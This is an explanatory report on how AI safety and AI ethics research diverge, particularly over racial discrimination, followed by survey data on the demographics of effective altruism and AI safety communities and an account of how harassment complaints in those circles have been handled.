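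AI companies' safety policies cover existential risks, but they also cover cyberattacks, which could do enormous damage without threatening the species. Supporters of a narrower scope could argue that existential risks by definition threaten all of humanity, while racism harms some groups far more than others, but that argument would also exclude cyberattacks. If safety includes disasters of that size, they need a reason other than extinction for leaving out large-scale discrimination.

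Discrimination could also matter to AI safety without being a catastrophe itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by today's systems could make other existential risks worse. On this view, a government that has lost its citizens' trust, for example, would be less able to manage a pandemic or an arms race. The paper describes mechanisms and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work, so it gives a reason to study the connection but not to rank bias above loss of control.

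### What safety researchers write about

Silva and Oduro also tested their view of the field against published research. They stated three expectations, along with the results that would have contradicted each one:

- Research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety papers appear. A rise there alongside safety would count against this.
- Safety researchers would rely on measurements of models. The expectation would fail if they used evidence from people, working systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do.
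- Researchers would describe racial harm as bias, even when safety measures caused it. Frequent use of safety terms for such harm would contradict this.

The study covered the 69,290 main-track papers with usable abstracts that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four machine-learning conferences supplied 76.5% of these, three language-processing conferences 21.1%, and three conferences on ethics and society 2.5%. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second, more detailed pass removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

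The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for examining the inner workings of image generators and tests it on bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss the control of AGI. No safety paper is mainly about race or names Black or African-diaspora communities.

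The two fields also differ in whom they mention and what evidence they use:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| analyse the inner workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| draw on audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

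Ethics papers rarely name Black communities either. Silva and Oduro found 77 that do, or 1.8%. Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race, and more than half of these refer only to unspecified minorities.

All three expectations held, though Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the counts also include a surprise. Almost three-quarters of safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about biological weapons, scheming by AI systems, keeping control of them, or testing them for dangerous capabilities. The typical safety abstract therefore mentions neither racism nor extinction, so it is hard to see the whole field as a judgement about whose catastrophe matters.

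A rough calculation shows how much this affects the result. Race comes up in 0.4% of safety papers and 10.5% of ethics papers, almost thirty times as often. If every paper that mentions race also mentions harm to people, then among papers that mention such harm, race comes up in 8 of 246 safety papers (3.3%) and 442 of 3,286 ethics papers (13.5%), about four times as often. On that assumption, most of the gap exists because safety researchers seldom mention harm to people in their abstracts, and the rest because they mention race less often when they do.

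The same figures bear on the argument about distraction. Ethics rose from about 4.6% to 6.0% of all accepted papers while safety was growing fast, so safety did not displace it overall. But at the machine-learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Nobody can tell from these counts how much ethics research there would have been without the growth in safety research.

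### How far the definitions produced the result

The language model could put each paper into only one class, and it was instructed to classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Part of the result therefore follows from the sorting rules, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. They chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action, and they wanted to know where research on race falls under that definition.

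A comparison with Roytburg and Miller's data shows how much the choice of definition matters. The two studies had 4,317 papers in common, and Roytburg and Miller classed 1,882 of these as safety. In their first pass, Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% of those 1,882 as safety, with 31.0% under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6%, or about 180 papers, under ethics. With the broader definition, more research on harm to people would have counted as safety.

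Silva and Oduro offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. One is how often safety papers mention race at all. This check is weaker than they suggest, because the sorting had already moved most papers about racial bias out of the safety group.

Another check is the vocabulary researchers use. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the racial harm in safety terms, either alone or alongside ethics terms. This check is better evidence because it covers both classes. But the model that judged the vocabulary was given each paper's class, which may have influenced its judgements. A second model agreed with 96% of these judgements on the papers that both models classified as race-focused, but it was given the same information.

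The strongest check is where the papers appeared, since that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of safety. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all papers in the study. The four machine-learning conferences, which publish most safety research, had 30. This shows a real separation, which could result from prejudice, a sensible division of labour, or researchers sending their work to the reviewers most likely to understand it.

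Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a safety paper that tested a model on speakers of several dialects but mentioned this only in the body. They describe their figures as a record of what researchers in each field choose to put forward. They also left out journals, workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for bias might well appear.

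One author checked 131 labels on which the two language models disagreed, and agreed with the study's labels in 73% of cases, or 86% for labels about race. All four mistakes about naming Black communities were omissions, so the true number is at least a little above 77. Nobody checked the papers on which both models might have made the same mistake.

The study's most persuasive evidence comes from a handful of papers about safety measures themselves. Developers filter abusive language out of chatbots and train models to avoid it. Several papers found that these measures harm people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, whose ordinary phrases a filter can mistake for abuse. The papers presented these findings as ethics, but whoever builds a safety filter is responsible for its errors, much as a car maker is responsible for airbags that injure short drivers.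 This argument for counting some discrimination as a safety problem does not depend on any theory about the field's origins.

### What company safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises to act, and concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Silva and Oduro checked whether the frameworks covered in the 2026 International AI Safety Report address discrimination, and found two that do. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

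Other frameworks omit discrimination for a practical reason. A model has to be quite capable before it can help someone build a weapon, so a company can watch for when it gets close. But a crude program can discriminate as easily as an advanced one. A framework could still set a different kind of limit, such as one on the gap between a model's error rates for Black and white job applicants. Silva and Oduro object that most frameworks set no such limit, even for housing, employment or criminal justice. A company that leaves discrimination out of its framework may still test for bias under another policy, but it hasn't publicly promised to hold back a model because it discriminates.

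### The case for one broad field

In May 2023, existential-risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge organised a workshop that led to the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. Gideon Futerman of Oxford coordinated and mainly wrote the statement, and eighteen people signed it. The signatories disagreed about methods, politics and even the meaning of existential risk. Some counted threats to particular communities or "worlds" as existential risks, and the racism Silva and Oduro write about would clearly qualify under that definition.

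The signatories gave four reasons for welcoming such differences. Evidence about human extinction is thin, so pursuing several approaches is a sensible hedge. Disagreement can lead to ideas nobody would have had alone. Reducing risks takes political coalitions, which a broader field can build more easily. And since nobody knows which ethical theory is right, it would be rash to let one dominate. They wanted more work from anthropologists, political scientists and others, more people from outside northern Europe and the United States, and less power for a few funders. They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

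Readers on the EA Forum were divided. One wanted the signatories to say which neglected ideas deserved another look and which were rightly neglected. Another thought the praise of difference was insincere, because nobody was proposing to recruit more homophobes or Donald Trump supporters. This reader thought the signatories wanted the kinds of diversity the left already favours. Futerman called this an unfair accusation of bad faith. A third commenter, who described the Cambridge centre's internal discussions, warned that the most assertive dissenters can crowd out quieter ones when a field opens up.

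The request for specifics is a good one. Pluralism is a reason to let someone who studies racism as an existential risk make their case, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to give them. The statement is also about the study of existential risk as a whole and contains no proposal about discrimination by AI systems.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad view of AI safety. They warn that tying the field closely to existential risk may exclude people who care about safe systems for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose useful safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on everyday problems. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail. They conclude that AI safety continues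 a long engineering tradition that includes making aircraft and medicines safe.

The definition affects this result too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" is bound to find many papers about noisy data. They also left out most preprints and all online forums, where people write more about extinction. Their review shows that a large body of technical safety work has little to do with existential risk, but it doesn't show how much of the whole field that work makes up.

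Even a field this broad might neglect discrimination, since none of the eight types of risk in the review is about it. Some discrimination still fits easily within those types. If a face-recognition system makes more mistakes on darker skin because its makers trained it mostly on photographs of white people, an engineer can treat this as a failure to cope with unfamiliar data. A program that predicts which tenants the police will arrest is harder to fit. It may predict accurately, as its designers intended, and still be unjust because the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

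### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same group. This percentage measures homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Each field also has its own figure. Suppose there are 100 links, with 50 between safety researchers, 30 between ethics researchers, and 20 across the fields. Overall homophily is 80%, but it is 71% for safety researchers (50 of the 70 links that involve them) and 60% for ethics researchers (30 of 50). The separate figures are lower because each link across the fields counts toward both fields' totals.

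In the real network, homophily was 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller ruled out chance by shuffling the authors' labels 1,000 times while keeping the links fixed.

They also found that the most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, and concluded that cooperation is fragile because it depends on so few people. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in a field where a few prolific people have many collaborators.

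Their other measure of distance also shows a less dramatic divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network, but the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0%. People in the two fields seldom write papers together, but they are not unusually far apart when linked through their co-authors.

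In their 2026 count, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put nearly all papers under disengagement. They also describe three ways the two sides can engage. "Radical confrontation" is an attempt to discredit the other side. In "compartmentalised coexistence", the two sides share a conference or a project but each keeps to its own subject. "Critical bridging" is work on common problems that is open about disagreements.

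About 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers were confrontational, while 1.2% of ethics papers and 2.1% of safety papers tried to bridge the two fields. These percentages are small and depend partly on a language model's judgement. When the researchers first scored a sample themselves, their agreement was only fair to moderate. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons justified, which makes the final agreement look better than an independent check would.

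They don't think every paper should try to connect the two fields. Confrontation can expose assumptions that go unchallenged in polite collaboration, and researchers in separate fields can pursue their own ideas without diluting them. But separation is harmful when it leaves a problem that neither field addresses.

### Problems that need both

Safeguards are the clearest example. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made a model more biased against marginalised groups, and a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A safety team that measures only toxicity will miss the added bias, which an ethics team can't fix if it never builds filters. The two researchers want systematic studies of how safeguards interfere with each other and who is harmed as a result.

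Papers that engage with the other field don't yet do much of this. About half of those that try to bridge the two fields mention discrimination, exclusion or toxic language as a risk, compared with 35% of papers that don't engage. But they are, if anything, less likely to offer methods for making systems fairer, and none of the 59 addresses how to protect models against attack. Most of the shared work is about values and governance, such as whose morals a chatbot should follow.

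Roytburg and Miller make three recommendations to bring the technical work together. Researchers should design common tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Conferences should hold joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. AI safety and AI ethics researchers should also borrow each other's methods. For example, an auditor could use interpretability to find out why a model rejects certain applicants, and safety researchers could use the participatory methods of AI ethics to learn which values people want a system to follow.

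Researchers designing a joint test would still have to choose between definitions of fairness, because mathematicians and lawyers use several and a system often can't satisfy them all. Roytburg and Miller report that engineers also find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a model. A joint test would force researchers to define these terms exactly, which would help engineers but could reduce a complicated injustice to whatever is easiest to measure.

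Research with people could guard against that. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers across both fields what prevents such research. Respondents from every background thought it valuable. They most often blamed a lack of time, money and access to participants, and some described resistance from mentors and institutions. Technical researchers tended to value it less than other respondents did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited most respondents through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so technical researchers elsewhere may well be more reluctant.

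## Who belongs to these communities and why

The EA Survey, which the think tank Rethink Priorities runs every year or two, is the nearest thing to a census of effective altruists, since nobody keeps a membership list. The latest full edition, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in their own words. Three-quarters of respondents were White.

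They were also highly educated and mostly left-wing. Among those who named a university, about 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25. About 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% were libertarian. About a third lived in the United States and one in seven in Britain. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, although the movement began by trying to help people there.

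### How the membership has changed

| Year | Men | Women | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | 22.5% | not available | 25 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

Women's share of respondents rose until 2018 and has gone up and down since. The racial mix has changed much more, with the share who are not White rising from 11.5% to 25% in seven years.

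These figures describe the people who answered, and nobody knows how closely those people resemble the whole movement. The organisers suspect that less involved members are less likely to take part. In CEA's registration data for events held around 2020 and 2021, women and non-binary people made up 32% to 40% of attendees, depending on the event, and people who were not White made up 27% to 49%. In the 2020 survey, those groups made up about 30% and 18.5% of respondents. Attendees tended to be younger than respondents and were more often students, which may explain some of the difference.

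The number of people answering the gender question also fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of respondents on the left shrank and the share on the centre-left grew. One forum member guessed that left-wingers had quit EA over its scandals, so the organisers looked for the same people in both surveys. They couldn't find 77% of the 2022 left-wingers in the 2024 data, but the figure was similar for the centre-left (73%) and the centre (74%), and higher for the few people on the right. Of the 228 left-wingers they did find, 61 now described themselves as centre-left. The shift is therefore probably due more to people changing their views, or their labels, than to left-wingers quitting.

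### Women in AI safety

Established AI safety researchers seem to be more heavily male than effective altruists. When the technology company AE Studio surveyed people working on alignment, it found nine men for every woman. Better evidence about people trying to enter the field comes from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each round.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants over four rounds, ending with cohort 10 in summer 2026. Although it has no named author, it is best read as a self-assessment, because it uses the programme's own application records and mentors' evaluations, and MATS (2026) describes the wider project as preparation for choosing the autumn 2026 fellows.

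In the table, "passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard. For cohorts 7 and 8, MATS had to use a substitute measure. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each rate is.

| Cohort | Women among applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24.4% | 8.2% (5.9 to 11.4) | 11.1% (6.7 to 17.8) |
| 8 | 27.0% | 7.0% (5.2 to 9.4) | 5.3% (3.0 to 9.0) |
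| 9 | 29.3% | 9.3% (7.0 to 12.2) | 10.2% (6.8 to 15.2) |
| 10 | 31.3% | 8.3% (6.7 to 10.2) | 7.0% (4.9 to 9.8) |

Women passed more often than men in two cohorts and less often in the other two, and the intervals for men and women overlap in all four. Across all the cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) passed. With samples of this size, the true gap could be up to about two percentage points in either direction.

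At this stage, MATS doesn't seem to reject women at a noticeably higher rate than men. But equal pass rates could hide mentors' bias against women if women apply only when they are unusually well qualified, or bias in their favour if efforts to attract women bring in weaker candidates.

The figures also give little information about what happens earlier. About 2,200 people applied to cohort 10, but the comparison covers only the 1,373 who completed an application and gave their gender. It leaves out women who never heard of MATS, couldn't leave a job for it, or looked at the mentors and decided they wouldn't fit in. In the winter of 2023–24, the programme had twelve male mentors for every female one.

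The share of women among applicants has grown, but their share of those who passed has not. Women were 30% of those who passed in cohort 7 and 28% in cohort 10, though these percentages represent only 14 and 30 women. The rise among applicants was also less steady than the table suggests. By an earlier MATS count, women were about 18% of applicants in winter 2023–24 and 28% the following summer, so their share dipped in cohort 7.

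These numbers are typical of the AI industry. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) cites LinkedIn data showing that women made up 26% of new US hires for AI roles in 2025, compared with half of new hires in other occupations. CIO Dive gives lower figures from the same research for some of the best-paid work, including 18% for technical staff positions. Worldwide, women were less than a third of the people on LinkedIn with AI skills, according to Down To Earth's *AI risks deepening gender gaps in workforce, warns World Economic Forum*.

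MATS attracts a slightly higher share of women than American employers hire for AI roles, and EA's share is almost exactly the same as the employers'. This comparison makes EA look better than it should, because companies hiring engineers have to choose from a mostly male profession. EA also wants people to work on global health and animal welfare, so the shortage of women in computing can't fully explain its gender balance.

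### Better recruitment or more departures

In the EA Survey, people who joined recently are more likely to be women than people who joined long ago. One plausible explanation is that EA has become better at recruiting women, given that in 2018 CEA published its position on diversity and made community health one of its main projects. But the same pattern would appear if women left faster than men.

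Suppose EA recruits 60 men and 40 women every year. Eight years after joining, half of the men but only a quarter of the women are still involved, which leaves 30 men and 10 women. In a survey, women would make up 40% of this year's recruits and 25% of those from eight years ago, even though recruitment had never changed. The percentages would be the same if EA used to recruit 25% women, now recruits 40%, and loses men and women at the same rate.

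The share of women in EA has been roughly flat since 2018, which counts somewhat against the optimistic explanation. If EA were recruiting more women and keeping them as long as men, that share should have risen. A more direct test would be to check whether the share of women among people who joined in a single year, such as 2018, falls from one survey to the next.

Rethink Priorities has also asked members how satisfied they are with the community and whether they expect to stay. In 2024, men rated their satisfaction at 7.24 out of 10 on average and everyone else at 6.88, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. On a scale from 1 to 7, men rated their likelihood of being involved in three years at 5.58 on average and everyone else at 5.41. Both gaps remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between respondents. White and non-White members gave nearly identical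 answers to both questions, and non-White members were less likely to say that EA had harmed their mental health (10.6%, compared with 15.6% of White members).

These results are consistent with women leaving at a slightly higher rate, but don't suggest that people of colour do. However, the results come only from people who hadn't left. A woman who left in 2019 because she was miserable wouldn't have filled in a survey in 2024, so the averages probably overstate how happy people have been in the community over its full history.

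### How people first hear about EA

Men and women tend to discover EA in different ways. The last column below estimates how many of the people who came by each route were women, based on the survey's percentages and its overall numbers of men and women.

| Where they first heard of EA | Women | Men | Women's share of that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they knew | 25.5% | 15.2% | 39% |
| Local or university group | 11.4% | 7.2% | 38% |
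| 80,000 Hours | 19.5% | 14.3% | 34% |
| Podcast | 4.4% | 8.3% | 17% |
| LessWrong | 3.6% | 7.7% | 15% |
| Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog | 3.4% | 9.9% | 12% |

There is good evidence that how people first hear of EA affects who joins. In 2014, 39% of survey respondents had first heard of it through LessWrong, a mostly male website, and by 2024 fewer than 10% had. A movement that found so many of its early members there was bound to start out mostly male. Women's share of the movement rose over the same years that its dependence on LessWrong fell.

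The table also shows that women were considerably more likely than men to have heard of EA from someone they knew, and more likely to say that personal contacts had helped them get involved. This complicates the common complaint that recruiting through friends keeps women out. Friends may still pass over many women who would have liked to join, but women made up a smaller share of the people who came through blogs and podcasts.

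People of colour were more likely than White respondents to first hear of EA through 80,000 Hours (22.4% compared with 13.4%). They were also more likely to come through local and university groups, and much less likely to come through podcasts. An organisation that wanted a more racially diverse intake could expand groups and careers advice, which is easier than expanding people's circles of friends.

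### Networks and funding

Some people in AI safety explicitly argue for recruiting one's friends. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem almost doubles their own lifetime impact, which people call the multiplier effect. *Now What*, a LessWrong post about building the field, describes a newcomer who hopes to bring in "two other people like me". "Like me" presumably means equally able and committed, but a physics student's friends are often other physics students, and most physics students are men.

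In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how this works, and they published the results in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job at a tech company building language models. The student realises only later that the same community shaped each of these decisions and is now also influencing governments and the press.

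Ahmed described the people behind this composite in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team started with the FTX Future Fund and looked at who did AI safety work. Many had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and some philosophy. They had read the same few books. Philanthropists paid for the student groups, fellowships and boot camps through which people met and found jobs. Most of those she interviewed struck her as very earnest, and not all considered themselves effective altruists. Often they wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without being laughed at.

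Ahmed is a critic of the field, and starting from one fund's grants would tend to lead her team to the field's best-connected people. Her account still explains a lot about who joins without assuming that anyone is prejudiced. If the money goes to groups at a few universities, and those groups attract students from a few departments, the people who enter the field through them will resemble the students in those departments.

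Hiring through personal connections reinforces the pattern. Alex Altair, a researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger from the internet. This saves a small team a great deal of time, but it also means that a stranger has to be better than an acquaintance to get the same job.

Reputation matters more where there are few independent checks on the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are a very small sample, but if they are typical, a newcomer with a good result still needs somebody to vouch for it.

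AI safety has become somewhat easier to enter for people who have not trained as machine-learning engineers. Bo and colleagues note that the field has responded to criticism of its uniformity by taking in subjects to which such people can contribute, such as technical governance and the safety of whole systems.

### Interests, money and treatment

Some of the gender gap reflects what people want to work on. Among 719 people who applied to MATS in 2024 and gave their gender, interpretability attracted the highest share of men and AI governance the highest share of women. MATS staff thought this was probably due to people's earlier training, since about 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men and about 60% of people in the humanities are women. A funder that mainly pays for technical research will therefore get mostly male applicants, even if it treats all applicants fairly.

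Effective altruists show a similar split in their careers. In the 2024 survey, 20.2% of men and 14% of women had chosen research as their main way of doing good, while women more often chose building organisations (13% against 7.8%) or communication. The survey can't show whether women prefer these jobs or are steered towards them.

Demographic groups differ less in their opinions about causes than one might expect. In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss found that highly involved men and women supported longtermist causes equally, but that women and non-binary people rated near-term causes such as global poverty higher. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that in 2022 being male and being White both predicted a preference for longtermist causes over near-term ones, after controlling for age and involvement. In the 2024 results, which Ballan summarises in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community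 members prioritize?*, demographics played only a limited role, though women and non-binary people still rated some near-term causes higher.

Even a modest difference in which causes men and women favor could affect who stays. People who gave AI risk a high priority were more satisfied with the community in 2024, while satisfaction dropped among those who gave global poverty the highest priority. One member who works outside AI safety wrote that people like them gain less from the community, professionally and socially, in 2026 than in 2022. If women are more attached to the causes that EA now talks about less, more of them will leave, even when everyone treats them well.

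Money probably also keeps some people out. Ahmed contrasts alignment jobs at Anthropic, where salaries might reach $400,000, with the research that volunteers write for web forums. Writing unpaid posts for a year in the hope that an employer notices is possible for someone with savings, but usually not for someone who sends money home to their parents.

The EA Survey's organisers think members come from strikingly privileged backgrounds, and in 2020 few respondents reported that their families had been short of money or work when they were children. This suggests that people from poorer families are less likely to join. The survey hasn't included questions about income since then, so it can't show whether this also disproportionately keeps out women or people of colour.

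Bad treatment has also driven people out of EA, as accounts of harassment clearly show. Satisfaction scores can't show whether someone left for this reason or because they had a baby, found a better job or lost interest in discussions about AI. Interviews with former members would help, as would asking people why they left soon after they go, before they stop answering emails from EA organisations.

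### Attempts to widen entry

MATS has changed how it chooses people. Until cohort 10, each research team reviewed its own applicants, which gave an advantage to anyone the team already knew. The programme now runs a central review in which reviewers don't see some of the applicants' details. A language model first screens out those who clearly fall short, and a later stage scores the rest against set criteria. For empirical research, the score is:

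0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS then multiplies the research-skills part by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, by 0.85 if it comes from a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it is distant. If a machine-learning researcher and a psychologist would each score 80 on everything, the researcher keeps all 80 points, while the psychologist, whose experience is rated distant, gets 24 + 28 + 12 = 64. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants go on to apply to particular mentors. The penalty has a sensible purpose, since fellows have to start research quickly. But a central review can remove the advantage of knowing a mentor and still favour the disciplines that already supply most of the field.

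The new process produced no clear change in how men and women fared. MATS concluded that it needs at least two more cohorts before it can judge the effect. Similarly, several of the EA organisations Wise described hid applicants' names and saw no apparent difference.

The figures for open programmes are more encouraging. In the 2024 survey, 10.7% of women said that EA Virtual Programs, a set of online discussion courses, had been important in getting them involved, compared with 6.3% of men. The same was true of 12% of people of colour and 5.8% of White respondents. Women were also more likely than men to mention EAGx, a series of regional conferences (19.2% against 13.2%). People can take an online course without living near an EA group or knowing anyone, which may be why these programmes reach people whom the blogs miss. The figures don't show how many of these people would have joined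 anyway.

Other projects serve particular groups. Black in AI Safety and Ethics brings together Black people who work in the two fields or want to. Magnify Mentoring, formerly called WANBAM, finds mentors for women, non-binary people and trans people of any gender. It worked with more than 500 people in its first two years. One round had 120 mentees from more than twenty countries, including Ghana, Mexico and the Philippines, and 40% of the mentees were people of colour.

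Someone from Magnify's mentoring programme pointed out how different its mentees were from the EA Survey's respondents, and asked whether the survey was missing people. The survey's organisers answered that a project designed to reach under-represented groups ought to look different. They were right about the statistics, but the mentees do show that there are interested people well outside the usual universities. They don't show whether mentoring helped those people get further. Magnify could find out by comparing its mentees' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

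## How harassment and sexism have been handled

In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism, who described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. People have argued ever since about whether harassment is more common in EA and AI safety than elsewhere. Many are more concerned about how badly organisations have dealt with complaints.

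### What the women described

TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts against messages and documents from the time, and with people they had confided in soon afterwards. Much of the alleged conduct took place in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Several of the accused men had influence over careers. One woman said a man who steered promising students towards sought-after jobs arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She said she then found that he expected her to stay in his home, where he made a crude sexual remark to her. Another was a 22-year-old student when a prominent man in AI, nearly twice her age, told her that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. Another woman accused the same man of trying to assault her in her sleep.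 A different woman said men at informal gatherings pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous relationships and shamed her when she refused.

The women who spoke to TIME thought the community was partly to blame. Effective altruists in the Bay Area often worked and lived together and dated each other, so a woman who reported a man could lose her friends and her job prospects at once. Many of the women wanted to stay anonymous because so few people and organisations control the best jobs. They also blamed the shortage of women and the movement's high aims, which they thought let men see themselves as good people however they treated those around them.

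Polyamory was the most disputed of these explanations. Some of the women said it gave powerful men a respectable way to recruit younger partners. When one of them complained about this on the EA Forum in 2022, a commenter called her post bigoted against polyamorous people. TIME acknowledged that many women happily choose such relationships. Monogamous men can also misuse their control over someone's career. The mixture of work, housing and romance therefore explains more of these accounts than polyamory does.

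In November 2026 the Washington Free Beacon reported on private sex parties in the Bay Area that some AI company employees attend, and cited critics who think women in AI feel professional pressure to go. The Reason column *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) objected that the Free Beacon article gave no evidence that anyone at these companies had pressed female staff to attend.

### When friends investigate friends

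TIME's most detailed case came from a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021, the former girlfriend of a man who helped run the house accused him of sexual misconduct. His female co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, and she wanted him to step down. He denied both allegations and told TIME that the co-leader was using them to keep control of the house.

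The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One guessed that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and worked out that everyone in the house therefore had a 27% to 96% chance of living with somebody who had "done something horrible". These figures fit a house with about 31 other people, if housemates are a random sample of the population. The chance that at least one of them has committed an assault is one minus the chance that none has:

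1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

1 − 0.90³¹ ≈ 96%

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance that somebody in the house has committed an assault when nobody has complained about anyone. The residents had to decide what to do about one man after two women had accused him, and the calculation leaves out those accusations.

They then brought in a mediator known in the community for handling such disputes. Both women said that she cast doubt on their accounts, worried about the man's career, and told them never to go to the police. The mediator disputed their version of what she said, telling TIME that she believed the women and that she often advises against involving the police because it can be unhelpful and retraumatising. In a separate dispute, she spoke to both sides and recommended a way forward while she was dating the accused man, a relationship that would have required an outside investigator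 to withdraw. She didn't consider her role an official mediation.

A month after TIME's report, Bloomberg published its own, based on interviews with eight women in rationalist, EA and AI safety circles. A passage in the forum post *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* describes harassment and abuse in these circles as "distressingly common". The two reports show that the problem went beyond one house or one man, but they can't show how common it was, because journalists look for people with something to report.

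### CEA's complaints procedure

Wise told TIME that she had dealt with about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She wanted misconduct to have consequences, but doubted that the movement was responsible for all of it, since an accused man's only connection to it may have been attending an event a couple of years earlier. She asked how anyone could tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem or sex problem or something else".

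In an August 2022 forum post, Wise had explained that CEA's Community Health team wants to act against bad behaviour and take the community's culture seriously, but also to avoid unfairly damaging someone's reputation and to give people "a second or third chance". The team therefore imposes restrictions as privately as it can. This lets it act on an unproven complaint without ruining a man who may be innocent. But nobody outside the team can check whether it acted, and a woman who meets the man elsewhere gets no warning.

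CEA has spent a good deal of money on this work. One forum member estimated that the team responsible has had five to seven full-time staff for years. The team's online reporting form has only one required field, and the team encourages people to report things that seem too minor to mention. The same member had recently reported a small concern and found it easy to do.

The procedure has failed in at least one serious case. Effective Ventures investigated how its organisations, including CEA, had handled an earlier complaint of sexual misconduct, and some of its findings concerned the Community Health team. CEA then revised its anti-harassment policy, but only after one of the women had gone public, according to Frances Lorenz, a former employee.

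### The case inside CEA

Lorenz helped run EA Global, CEA's main conference series. In February 2026 she published an account of how CEA had treated her complaint. In November 2024 a colleague, whom she didn't name, had written a long document containing private and sexualised material about her. He sent it to HR, the chief executive, his own manager and two other colleagues. At least 11 people at the organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it.

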